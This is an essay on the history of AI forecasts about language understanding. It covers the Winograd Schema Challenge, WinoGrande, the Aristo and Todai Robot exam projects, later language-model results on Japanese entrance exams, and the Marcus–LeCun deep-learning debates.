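Four teams entered six programs. Random guessing would have scored about 44%, and the best programs scored 48%. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected one team's entries. With corrected files, that team's best score rose to 58%, which was still far too low to reach the second round.

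The team, led by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, used deep learning. Most other contestants used explicit knowledge, but included only the facts needed for the published examples. Their programs did no better than chance on new examples. The organisers never held the contest again.

Researchers continued to test programs on the public schemas, usually on a fixed set of 273 sentences called WSC273. Most of the successful programs were built around a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing words or the words that come next. One way to test such a model is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and see which version of the sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Researchers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on similar problems.

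Kocijan and colleagues collected the scores:

| Date | System | Method | Score on WSC273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program | Rules applied to knowledge the program looks up | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Custom language model | No fine-tuning | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Larger language model, no fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Language model fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Language model fine-tuned on a large new set of problems | 90.1% |
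| 2020 | GPT-3 | Much larger language model, no fine-tuning | 88.3% |

The first score in the table is only a little better than guessing. Trichelair and colleagues calculated in 2018 that if ten programs guessed at random, the best would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. But the set is large enough to distinguish a program that guesses from one that answers as well as a person. In a 2015 test, people scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas. A later study reported that people scored 86.5% on the whole set, which Kocijan and colleagues considered anomalously low. RoBERTa's score was close to both human scores.

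Some of the apparent progress came from changing the question format. A benchmark released in 2018 turned schemas into true-or-false questions, so that systems had to judge, for example, whether "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from the sentence about the councilmen and the permit. Systems built on BERT, Google's language model, did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, and his colleagues turned the questions back into choices between nouns, and their fine-tuned BERT scored 74.7%. A month later RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, reached 89.0%, compared with 96.1% for people. These results showed that the earlier failures had understated what language models could do.

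### WinoGrande

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, the large new set that raised RoBERTa's score, in 2019. They thought programs were approaching human scores on the original schemas without acquiring common sense, so they set out to build a harder test. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences and were told to avoid giving the answer away through word associations. Other workers checked that people could find the answers easily.

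The researchers then removed sentences that a program could answer from superficial patterns. They used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers on those numbers, and discarded sentences that more than three-quarters of the classifiers got right. After repeated rounds, 12,282 sentences remained. People scored 94% on the new test, and RoBERTa scored 79.1%.

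The gap soon closed. By 2021 a system called UNICORN, based on Google's T5 language model, had scored 91.3%.

WinoGrande was also less carefully made than the original. The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no twin. Without a twin, a sentence lacks the protection against shortcuts that made schemas attractive. Some questions contained their own answer, including one that described tablecloths as square and then asked whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. In others, the intended meaning was hard for anyone to work out.

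*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that researchers still often use WinoGrande to evaluate new language models. But UNICORN had already come within three points of the human score in 2021, so the test can show little of the progress made by the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

### The mistake about learning from text

Ortiz's forecast was right. The 2018 contest didn't take place, but no program was close to passing that February, and the best 2018 system in the table scored 63.7% on WSC273. His success is weak evidence about the longer term, though, because RoBERTa scored above 90% only 21 months after his deadline.

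The designers wrongly forecast that hand-written knowledge would be the best route. Learning from text helped enormously, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning succeeded "in contrast to our expectations and predictions". GPT-3 is especially strong evidence against the 2012 position, because it scored 88.3% without being fine-tuned on schemas.

The designers were wrong to believe that a large body of text would be of little help, but their design rule can be defended. It required only that no "obvious" statistical test should work, and a network with more than a hundred billion adjustable settings is arguably not an obvious test.

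A symbolic program built by Arpit Sharma in 2019 shows that the knowledge-based approach had more trouble converting ordinary English into a usable form than drawing inferences once the facts were in that form. When people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, the program solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set of schemas. When software prepared the sentences, the same reasoning method solved fewer than half. Language models avoided the conversion by working directly from the text.

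Marcus had also doubted that a pass was near. In July 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that a perfect score from Google or Facebook would have "astounded" him (*Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots’ Stupidity*, 2016). Neither company had entered, although researchers at both had suggested, without giving a date or score, that they were making major progress on language. Symbolic researchers were therefore wrong in this case, but we can't tell from it whether deep-learning researchers would have forecast the result any better.

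### Whether a pass showed common sense

Kocijan and colleagues also concluded that the test had failed. It was easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers intended, but it did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. The designers had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to use it too.

Some schemas turned out not to be Google-proof. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so word associations are enough to work out what "it" refers to. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273.

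That flaw is too small to explain the high scores. A program that answered all 37 correctly and guessed at the rest would score about 57%. To reach 90.1%, RoBERTa must have answered at least 88% of the other sentences correctly, so it had learned more than the easy associations that the designers had overlooked.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues raised a broader objection, arguing that scores were inflated by lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge leaking in from the training data. Marking each sentence separately is lenient because a program that understands a pair should get both sentences right. A program that gets 90% of sentences right may have solved only 80% of the pairs, since each mistake could fall in a different pair. When Elazar's team corrected for all three problems, the scores of existing language models fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues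 point out that the team studied only fine-tuned systems, so the results don't settle what GPT-3 could do.

Other researchers tested whether models could recognise the reason for an answer. WinoWhy (2020) and WinoLogic (2021) contain correct and incorrect explanations for the original schemas. A model might correctly choose the trophy but fail to identify the explanation that large things don't fit into small containers. Kocijan and colleagues reported that models that could solve schemas often couldn't identify the right explanations. This is better evidence than the flawed sentences because it tests the inference the answer was supposed to require.

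One could reasonably reply that the designers treated a pass as strong evidence of something like thinking in 2012, and that two of them decided it was weak evidence only after programs had passed. The two also assumed the point in dispute when they wrote that a program had scored 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If researchers treat every pass as proof that the test was too easy, no result can count as progress, so they need evidence from outside the test that the programs lack common sense.

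The explanation tests provide some of that evidence. The objection also predates the high scores. Hofstadter raised it in 2011, and in 2013 several researchers, including Ortiz, suggested that programs should have to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they saw no clear way to grade explanations. They knew the test might have this weakness, so the later criticism was not simply an excuse for a failed forecast.

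Hofstadter was only partly right, however. He expected engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of problem. That fairly describes training RoBERTa on thousands of similar sentences, but it doesn't fit GPT-3, which did almost as well without such training. A general method for learning from text could solve the schemas, which neither Hofstadter nor the designers had expected.

The designers were thus wrong about how well learning from text would work, and their test was also too narrow to show whether a machine had common sense. But the evidence that language models lacked common sense comes from systems built by about 2022, and it doesn't show whether the models of 2026 lack it too.

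People who worked on learning from text didn't necessarily think it had solved the problem either. Yejin Choi, whose group created WinoGrande, argued that AI was still "narrow and brittle" because it lacked common sense. But in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022), she stressed the value of language for modelling intuitive reasoning and the fundamental limits of logic. She agreed with Davis and Marcus about what machines couldn't do, but disagreed with the symbolic tradition about how to fix it.

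### Later tests

Newer tests are designed to separate common sense from familiarity with the questions. *WinoWhat* rewords WinoGrande's sentences so that the missing noun comes at the end. A model with common sense should do equally well on both versions, while one that depends on particular wording may not. *WinoWhat* also groups the questions by the kind of knowledge they need and checks whether they appeared in the models' training text.

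*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recommends comparing results on specially written schemas with results on pronouns in ordinary text. The schemas cover few of the ways people use pronouns. For example, they always name both possible referents, but people also say things like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home" without having mentioned any staff.

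Some commonsense tests don't use pronouns. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) finds that language models' predictions don't reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. This failure, in models several years newer than GPT-3, is a more direct sign of missing everyday knowledge than getting a pronoun wrong. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines whether models take account of unstated constraints that people often notice.

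None of these tests covers the whole range of common sense, so the objection that Kocijan and colleagues made to the original would apply even to a perfect score on any one of them. They doubted that any collection of short, similar questions could be enough. They suggested having a program read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Such tests are much harder to mark. Of 48 tasks labelled "common sense" in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found only one that allowed free-form answers.

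## Two exam projects: a school science test and the University of Tokyo entrance exam

The Winograd Schema Challenge relied on questions that a few researchers wrote slowly by hand. School exams supply ready-made questions, and anyone can compare a program's mark with a student's. In the 2010s the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tried to build a program that could pass an American science test for eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14 years old. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) chose a harder target, the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo. In 2016 leaders of both projects blamed disappointing scores on machines' inability to understand what they read. A program built on language models scored above 90% on part of the science test in 2019, and later models passed the Tokyo exam.

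### The science contest of 2015 and 2016

The Allen Institute launched its exam project, Aristo, in 2014. Oren Etzioni ran the institute and Peter Clark led the project. They tested Aristo on the Regents science exams, which New York State sets for its schools. Its first version scored well below 50% on multiple-choice questions for fourth-graders, who are about nine.

In September 2015 Aristo still wasn't close to passing the fourth-grade test, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015). The pass mark was 65%. Aristo could attempt only the multiple-choice questions, which made up about two-thirds of the test. It correctly answered about 75% of those without diagrams and 45% of those with diagrams. On eighth-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams, it scored 63%.

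Etzioni gave no year by which he expected a program to pass, but he argued that passing would be meaningful because a program would need common sense to interpret the questions. Ernest Davis, who had helped design the Winograd test, disagreed. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014), he argued that examiners ask about things that people find difficult and leave out what everyone knows, which is the knowledge a program may lack. He suggested asking a program when Sally's favourite cow, which died yesterday, will be alive again.

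The institute then held a contest for outsiders on the eighth-grade questions, which ran from October 2015 to February 2016. The first prize was $50,000, and 780 teams took part. Every question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. To stop teams from answering by hand, the organisers hid the 2,583 real test questions among more than 18,000 artificial ones.

A simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%, and the winning program scored 59.31%. Its builder, Chaim Linhart, had it search study guides, textbooks and Wikipedia for text that matched each answer. The program also used clues from the form of the questions, such as the length of the answers, but Linhart estimated that searching alone could have scored up to 55%.

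Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, concluded that no existing system could get beyond the surface of a text to its meaning and then reason to the answer. A high score, they wrote, would therefore take more than "merely sophisticated information retrieval". All three prizewinners thought that deeper reasoning about meaning, using scientific knowledge, was the key to reaching 80%.

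Amid the excitement when a program beat the world's best Go players in 2016, Etzioni, a co-author, said that AI was not nearly as advanced as it might seem and pointed to the failed science test, as Metz (2019) recalled in The New York Times.

### How Aristo reached 90%

Three years later Aristo scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade questions and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade (final-year) questions. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues explain how they did it in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019).

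Aristo was a collection of programs, called solvers, that scored the possible answers independently. Aristo then combined their scores. In the project's early years, the team relied on solvers that used retrieval, statistics or reasoning. One searched for a sentence that stated the answer. Another measured how often the words in the question and answer appeared together. A third broke sentences into simple facts and looked for the set that best connected the question to an answer.

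In 2019 Aristo still had eight solvers, but most of its success came from two that used BERT and RoBERTa, the language models that had also raised scores on Winograd schemas. Aristo retrieved background sentences and gave them to the model with the question and one possible answer at a time. The team had fine-tuned the models on general reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions.

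The score covered only part of the exam. Clark and colleagues left out every question with a diagram because they were studying language and reasoning. They also left out questions that required a written answer, most of which had diagrams. Only about a quarter of the eighth-grade questions remained, so a pupil could not pass the whole exam by answering only those.

The rise from about 60% to above 90% is only a rough comparison, since the contest used questions from private publishers and the 2019 result used New York's own papers. But Aristo's 63% in 2015 suggests that the improvement was real and large.

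Clark and colleagues also checked whether Aristo was exploiting flaws in the questions. It averaged 93.3% on three eighth-grade exams written after the project began. When they retrained a RoBERTa solver using the answer options without the questions, it scored 38% across all their tests. Adding four wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool Aristo, lowered its scores by only about ten points.

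A different set of tests, made up of simple exercises that Aristo had not trained on, gave Davis's objection more support. In one, Daniel picked up a football, dropped it and got some milk, and the question was how many objects he was holding. Aristo could answer questions about melting iron, but it scored 6% on these counting questions, well below chance, because it kept choosing "three". Clark and colleagues say it could learn these exercises almost perfectly with training, so the failure shows a gap in what Aristo had learned rather than a limit on what language models could learn.

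The result surprised Etzioni, who told GeekWire that "even a year ago, no one would have anticipated such rapid progress". He said this afterwards, so it isn't a forecast, but it is consistent with the pessimism he had expressed in 2016. Clark was still cautious, saying that Aristo struggled to predict what would happen if someone pulled the leaves off a plant, because it would have to imagine the situation.

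### The Todai Robot

Noriko Arai, a mathematician and logician at NII, began the Japanese project in 2011. She called it the Todai Robot, after the University of Tokyo's Japanese nickname, although it was only software. Unlike the Allen Institute, her team set deadlines. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) lists the targets as a high score on the National Center Test, a multiple-choice exam for university applicants, by 2016 and a pass in the University of Tokyo's own written exam in 2021.

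Yusuke Miyao, who helped direct the project, thought a university exam was a more reasonable target than a primary school one because it depended less on common sense. He gave the example of a factory that builds three cars a day and asked how long it would take to build twelve. A child can turn this into a calculation at once, but a program without information about cars or factories may fail to relate the numbers. Miyao thought calculating integrals would be far easier for such a program.

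The team built different programs for different subjects. In mathematics, one program translated the question into a formal statement, and another solved it with computer algebra. In physics, a simulator reproduced the situation in the question, such as a weight on a spring, and the program chose the answer closest to the result. For history, programs judged whether a statement in the exam followed from a sentence in a textbook or encyclopedia. Takuya Matsuzaki, who worked on mathematics, estimated that this design could in principle solve about half of the Center Test questions. He thought the robot would reach a passing score if the design were gradually extended.

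Arai was less definite. She said it was important to believe the targets were possible, but she also wanted to find out what could not be done and set it aside "for 30 years down the line".

The team tested the robot each year on mock exams. Japanese schools often report results as deviation scores, which set the average at 50 and each standard deviation at ten points. The following results come from NII's press release on the 2016 tests, *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上*.

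| Paper (maximum marks) | 2015 marks | 2015 deviation score | 2016 marks | 2016 deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (200) | 90 | 45.1 | 96 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 75 | 64.0 | 70 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 77 | 65.8 | 59 | 55.5 |
| English, written (200) | 80 | 48.4 | 95 | 50.5 |
| English, listening (50) | 16 | 40.5 | 14 | 36.2 |
| Physics (100) | 42 | 46.5 | 62 | 59.0 |
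| Japanese history (100) | 55 | 54.8 | 52 | 52.9 |
| World history (100) | 76 | 66.5 | 77 | 66.3 |
| **Total (950)** | **511** | **57.8** | **525** | **57.1** |

The robot's 2016 total gave it at least an 80% chance of admission to some course at 535 of Japan's 756 universities. But it had not improved relative to other candidates since 2015, and people had rewritten every physics question in a form the program could process and corrected some of its translations of the mathematics questions. Without those corrections, it would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper.

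The robot did much better on a mock version of the University of Tokyo's mathematics exam for science applicants. With no human help, it completely solved four of the six problems and scored 80 out of 120, for a deviation score of 76.2. But it scored 3 out of 20 for a long essay on the world history exam.

In November 2016 the team gave up on getting the robot into the University of Tokyo. The team had hoped to do so by March 2022, the end of Japan's fiscal 2021. The Japan Times (2016) quoted Arai as saying that AI was "not good" at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The researchers planned instead to study the skills that written answers require.

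In *AIが大学入試を突破する時代に求められる人材育成*, slides for a government panel that October, Arai showed that many students also had trouble understanding their textbooks. One passage explained that an enzyme can break down starch but not cellulose, which has a different shape. When she asked what cellulose differed from in shape, only 33% of the students tested at a leading Tokyo high school chose starch. She warned that students who solved problems as the robot did, without understanding the text, could be unemployed by 2030.

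### Later scores on the same exams

By 2019 the robot could score 154 on the written English paper but still had trouble finding the unnecessary sentence in a passage. According to Univ Journal, a new technique raised its score on the same paper to 185, compared with 95 in the 2016 mock exam. Even then, passing the University of Tokyo exam seemed difficult.

General-purpose chatbots eventually did what the robot could not. LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has tested ChatGPT on Japanese entrance exams every year since 2024. On the national test that replaced the Center Test, ChatGPT scored above 90% in 2025, 24.4 points better than the year before (ReseMom, 2025). In 2026 it averaged 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine (Kyodo News, *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*).

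AI took longer to pass the University of Tokyo exam. Kyodo News reported in *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* that GPT-4 failed in 2024 and OpenAI's o1 passed for the first time in 2025. In 2026 GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam and 452 on the humanities exam, including marks from the national test. The top successful human applicants scored 453 and 434, respectively. Teachers from the Kawaijuku cram school marked the written answers.

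The 2025 pass is in some doubt. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a LifePrompt official as saying that ChatGPT had not come within passing range the previous year. If the official was right, the first pass came in 2026.

Other companies' models also passed in 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496 on the science exam and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded every pass mark, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. In a separate test, the cram-school company Nagase gave three models the questions on the days of the exam, as soon as it ended, which reduced the chance that the models had found the answers online. Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) reports that all three scored above 80%. Their main weakness was diagrams. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance,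 worked out the equations for a region on a graph but could not draw it.

### Whether the leaders doubted machines or methods

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Prizewinners in the Allen contest, 2016: scores of 80% or more would need deeper reasoning about meaning (no year given) | Aristo scored 91.6% in 2019, mainly by using fine-tuned language models |
| Todai Robot team, 2013: a high score on the national test by 2016 | The robot was above average on six of eight papers in 2016, but too weak for the University of Tokyo |
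| Todai Robot team, 2013: a pass in the University of Tokyo exam in 2021 | A general-purpose language model first passed in 2025 or 2026 |
| Todai Robot team, 2016: gave up hope of a pass by March 2022 | The first pass came at least three years after that deadline |

Arai's team was too optimistic in 2013 but right in 2016 to give up on meeting its deadline. GPT-4 was far more capable than anything available to the team, and it still failed the exam two years after that deadline. General-purpose models later overcame the obstacle that Arai had named.

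Her remarks in 2013 suggest that much of her doubt was about methods. She said a learning program's accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain of the same size requires several times as much data as before. Japanese universities could not easily collect that much, and even twenty years of entrance exams would provide little. She therefore wanted methods that worked with little data, though she acknowledged that most of the field was moving the other way. Language models got around the shortage of exam papers by learning from huge amounts of ordinary text.

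In a 2013 interview with Fortune, she also called it foolish to believe that machines would think like humans. Exam scores can't refute that, because a program may reach the right answer in a very different way. But the later scores do bear on her 2016 explanation, which was about which questions AI could answer. They show that AI became able to answer questions that require a broad grasp of meaning.

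Gemini scored about 80% on the University of Tokyo's world history paper in 2026. ChatGPT earned only 25% on the same paper, slightly less than the 27% that the Todai Robot had earned on its mock paper ten years earlier. Given Gemini's score, ChatGPT's low mark reflects a weakness of one model and not of language models in general.

The Allen Institute's pessimism was more closely tied to the methods in its contest. Schoenick and colleagues were right that searching for matching text would not be enough. Whether the prizewinners were also right depends on what counts as reasoning. Aristo did not reason by applying explicit rules to symbols, as the symbolic tradition would have expected it to. Yet if someone changed "decreasing the cost of gasoline" to "increasing" it in a question about saving energy, Aristo could correctly change its answer. Clark and colleagues took this as evidence of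 "some form of reasoning". If it was, the prizewinners were right that reasoning was missing, but neither they nor the institute foresaw how soon language models would provide it.

Explicit methods had worked well where a program could translate the question into mathematics. The Todai Robot scored 80 out of 120 on a mock exam in 2016, while ChatGPT scored only 38 on the University of Tokyo's science mathematics paper in 2025, though the questions were different. ChatGPT scored 120 in 2026.

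## The dispute over whether neural networks could learn language, 2014 to 2019

While the exam projects struggled with programs that could not understand what they read, leading deep-learning researchers were telling the public that neural networks would soon learn to understand language. Gary Marcus replied that the networks would need help from other methods. The two sides argued in essays, on Twitter and on stage from 2014 to 2019. They seldom gave dates for their forecasts, and they disagreed more about how to improve machines than about what machines could already do.

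### Forecasts by Hinton, LeCun and Ng

In November 2014 Geoffrey Hinton answered questions from the public on Reddit, and KDnuggets reproduced his answers in *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). He expected the most exciting work of the next five years to be on "really understanding videos and text", and said he would be disappointed if by then nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened".

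Hinton gave no probability, but he named a milestone, really understanding videos, and a deadline, November 2019. He was arguably right if one-sentence descriptions of short YouTube clips count, since Subhashini Venugopalan and colleagues had a neural network writing them by 2015. But a program can caption a clip "a man is playing a guitar" without following a sequence of events, and in 2019 programs could still do little more than describe short clips. If understanding a video requires following its events, the milestone came about four years late, in February 2024, when Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model following the plot of a 44-minute silent film.

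In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Christopher Manning (2015) quotes another prediction from the same session, that a chip in the ear would translate speech "in a few years time". Hinton also said he had begun to believe that deep learning would manage "real reasoning in the not too distant future". Neither prediction gives a specific date to check it against.

In May 2015 Hinton told the Guardian about Google's work on "thought vectors", lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a thought. According to Android Authority (2015), he said they could give machines a human-like common sense within a decade. This report gives the forecast no verdict because it is the news site's paraphrase, not a first-hand statement. The outcome would also be hard to judge, since by May 2025 chatbots conversed fluently but language models still failed some tests of common sense.

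Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, called language understanding the "next big step for Deep Learning". Manning dates the remark to June 2015 but cites a Wired article from December 2014. LeCun gave no deadline, but he was right about the direction, since language models made their largest advances from 2018 onwards.

Andrew Ng then led an AI team of about 1,200 people at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), he offered business readers a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and finding abusive posts. But he also wrote that almost all recent progress came from programs that turn an input into a simple response, and that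 these programs needed a huge number of examples. He saw no clear path to higher levels of intelligence.

The Winograd schemas are a fair test of Ng's rule, because people understand the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase almost at once. Every program in the Winograd contest failed four months before his article appeared, and RoBERTa came close to human scores three years after. This task therefore could not be automated "now" in 2016, and readers can disagree about whether three years is the near future.

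Hinton made a bolder forecast in 2016, that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. They were still reading them in 2021. He later admitted the mistake, explaining that demand for healthcare can grow as it becomes easier to provide and that he had not fully understood what radiologists do. A forecaster could correctly predict how well software reads scans and still be wrong about whether radiologists would stop reading them, because that also depends on demand and on the rest of the job.

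### How language researchers responded

Language researchers saw these claims as a challenge to their field. At a deep-learning workshop in Lille in 2015, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence said that language research was like a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning, "waiting to be flattened". Manning, a Stanford language researcher who worked with neural networks himself, answered "Don't panic" in his essay, quoting *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

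He discussed two doubts that Michael Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had raised in September 2014. Jordan thought deep learning's results were weaker in language than in vision. He also doubted that researchers should tackle language by feeding huge amounts of data to a network whose workings nobody could inspect.

Manning agreed about the results. Deep learning had suddenly cut errors in speech and object recognition by 25% or 50%, but the gains in language had been smaller. Most of them came from representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. This didn't require a deep network. He thought dramatic gains might be possible only in tasks such as processing sound and images.

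This was a fair description of 2015, but the gap did not last. BERT, GPT-3 and their successors made the dramatic gains in language that Manning had thought might never come. They did so by training opaque networks on a great deal of data, a combination Jordan distrusted. Manning had been less convinced by Jordan's doubts about it.

Another reason for calm, he argued, was that the problems of language would remain whatever method people used, and that researchers who understood language would still have to design the systems. He especially wanted networks that built the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. Later language models learned to handle new and complicated sentences without being given a grammar, so his advice about design held up less well than his description of the results.

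### Marcus's case against relying on deep learning

Marcus set out the critics' case in *Deep Learning* (January 2018). He did not want researchers to abandon neural networks, and he accepted that they had transformed speech and image recognition. His main objection was that they worked well only on cases similar to their training examples.

Marcus illustrated this with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small neural networks to repeat whatever number he gave them. The networks received each number in binary, with separate inputs for 8, 4, 2 and 1. He trained them only on even numbers, which never use the input for 1. The networks learned to repeat even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on odd ones. Given 15 (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), a network answered 14. A person would have noticed that the output always matches the input, but training had never required the network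 to switch on the output for 1. Adding more units or layers did not help.

Those networks were tiny, so the result could not show much about the systems of 2018. But Marcus could also point to other people's recent experiments. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested 16 programs that answered questions about a passage. When they added a misleading sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. One program had correctly named John Elway as a winning quarterback until the researchers added a made-up sentence about a different game. Another team had trained a program to play the video game Breakout and found that it failed when they moved the paddle to a slightly different height.

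Marcus concluded that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that general intelligence would also require other techniques. He favoured hybrids in which neural networks handle perception and symbolic programs handle inference and abstraction. He did not say when progress would stop, so his warning can't be scored.

In June 2017, Marcus said in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* that it "could still be 20 to 50 years" before machines could read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. He added that current techniques were not strong enough for the hard problems in language and common sense. That same month, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind BERT and GPT-3. Though new, it was still a neural network trained on data, and much closer to the existing techniques than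 to the hybrids Marcus wanted.

### The replies and the debates

Deep-learning researchers answered within days. In a tweet reproduced in TNW's *That's not how any of this works*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called the article "disappointing" and complained that it barely addressed achievements such as translation. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), he also argued that neural networks do more than match inputs to outputs. A translation network reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and then writes the translation, and it did this better than any symbolic program ever had.

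LeCun agreed with Dietterich. He suggested that Marcus was confusing deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label every training example with the right answer. He said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

LeCun's point about supervised learning turned out to matter most. A network can also learn without labels by predicting a missing part of its data, such as the next frame of a video. Marcus had considered this method in his paper and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". He underestimated it, since language models learn this way and went on to answer many questions that require inference.

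Marcus and LeCun had already debated in person at New York University on October 5, 2017. *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, sets out the positions. LeCun's side expected general methods of learning from the environment to matter most, while Marcus's side held that machines would remain limited unless researchers built in much more machinery for particular kinds of problem. Language models support LeCun's position, since the transformer has no built-in grammar and researchers also use it for images.

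LeCun and Manning discussed the role of built-in structure in AI at Stanford in February 2018. The moderator, See, reported in *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* (2018) that Manning called such structure a "necessary good" and LeCun a "necessary evil". Manning argued that the design of a language network should reflect the way phrases contain other phrases. He believed the right structure would let machines learn abstract ideas from less data. He complained that researchers with enough data and computing power could succeed with "glorified nearest neighbor learning", in which a program finds a similar past example and reuses its answer.

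LeCun replied that any structure researchers build in rests on assumptions that will be wrong for some of the data. He wanted machines to learn by constantly predicting "everything from everything". Both men agreed that deep learning still had far to go on memory, planning, world knowledge and multi-step reasoning, and Marcus listed similar weaknesses. So in 2018 Marcus, a symbolic sympathiser, and LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, largely agreed on what machines lacked but recommended opposite remedies.

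Marcus found even more agreement with Yoshua Bengio, whom he debated in Montreal on December 23, 2019. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems but disagreed about terms and the history of different methods. Bengio had given a talk that month on moving deep learning from fast, intuitive judgements to slow, deliberate reasoning, which Marcus also thought it lacked. Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio* lists several written replies they exchanged after the debate, including Bengio's definition of deep learning and Marcus's "The Deep Learning Pivot".

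The definition of deep learning affected who could claim to be right. If it means any system of neural networks that learns from data, a network that learns to manipulate symbols is a success for deep learning, but Marcus could call the same network a hybrid. Neither man attached a date to his position, so the debate produced no forecasts that could be scored. OpenAI described GPT-3 five months after the debate.

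### Marcus's ten limits and the models of 2026

Marcus wrote "thus far" in nine of the ten headings on his list of limits, so later progress doesn't make his 2018 descriptions wrong, but it does show which limits lasted. Language models have gone a long way towards overcoming the five that concerned learning and understanding.

Marcus first criticized deep learning for needing so much data. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister aged over 10 but under 21 can use the word immediately, and he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from such a definition. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used them in sensible sentences. But the model had first trained on hundreds of billions of words and word fragments, far more than any person hears in a lifetime. Hinton acknowledged the difference in an interview reproduced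 on downes.ca, where he said that neural networks cope surprisingly well with little data relative to their size, "but people are even better".

Marcus also argued that networks could not transfer what they learned to a new task. For example, a network trained on Breakout failed when the paddle was moved. General-purpose models have since done well across the subjects of Japan's university entrance exams, so this criticism no longer applies to written tasks.

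Third, Marcus argued that networks had trouble with the structure of sentences. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", a reader has to connect "the teenager" with "set", although other words come between them. He cited a 2017 study in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that a transformer without built-in grammar rules matched people at a task of this kind after special training on many small invented languages.

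Marcus also said that networks were poor at inferring what a text doesn't state. A reader has to distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" to know whether John is leaving Mary. Models that regularly confused such sentences would have been very unlikely to pass the University of Tokyo's written exam.

The paper was most wrong about background knowledge. Marcus thought deep learning had "little to offer" on problems of common sense. He asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes and wrote, "No training set will tell us that." But a large enough collection of text describes repairs, materials and everyday accidents, and language models learned enough from it to give useful answers to such questions.

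Other limits have lasted longer. Marcus complained that neural networks lacked transparency, and researchers still cannot fully explain how a large network reaches a particular answer. He also said that networks learn correlations without representing causes. For example, taller children know more words, but growing taller doesn't teach them any. A current chatbot can explain this example, but its training data may include similar explanations, so a good answer doesn't show that it could find the cause in unfamiliar data.

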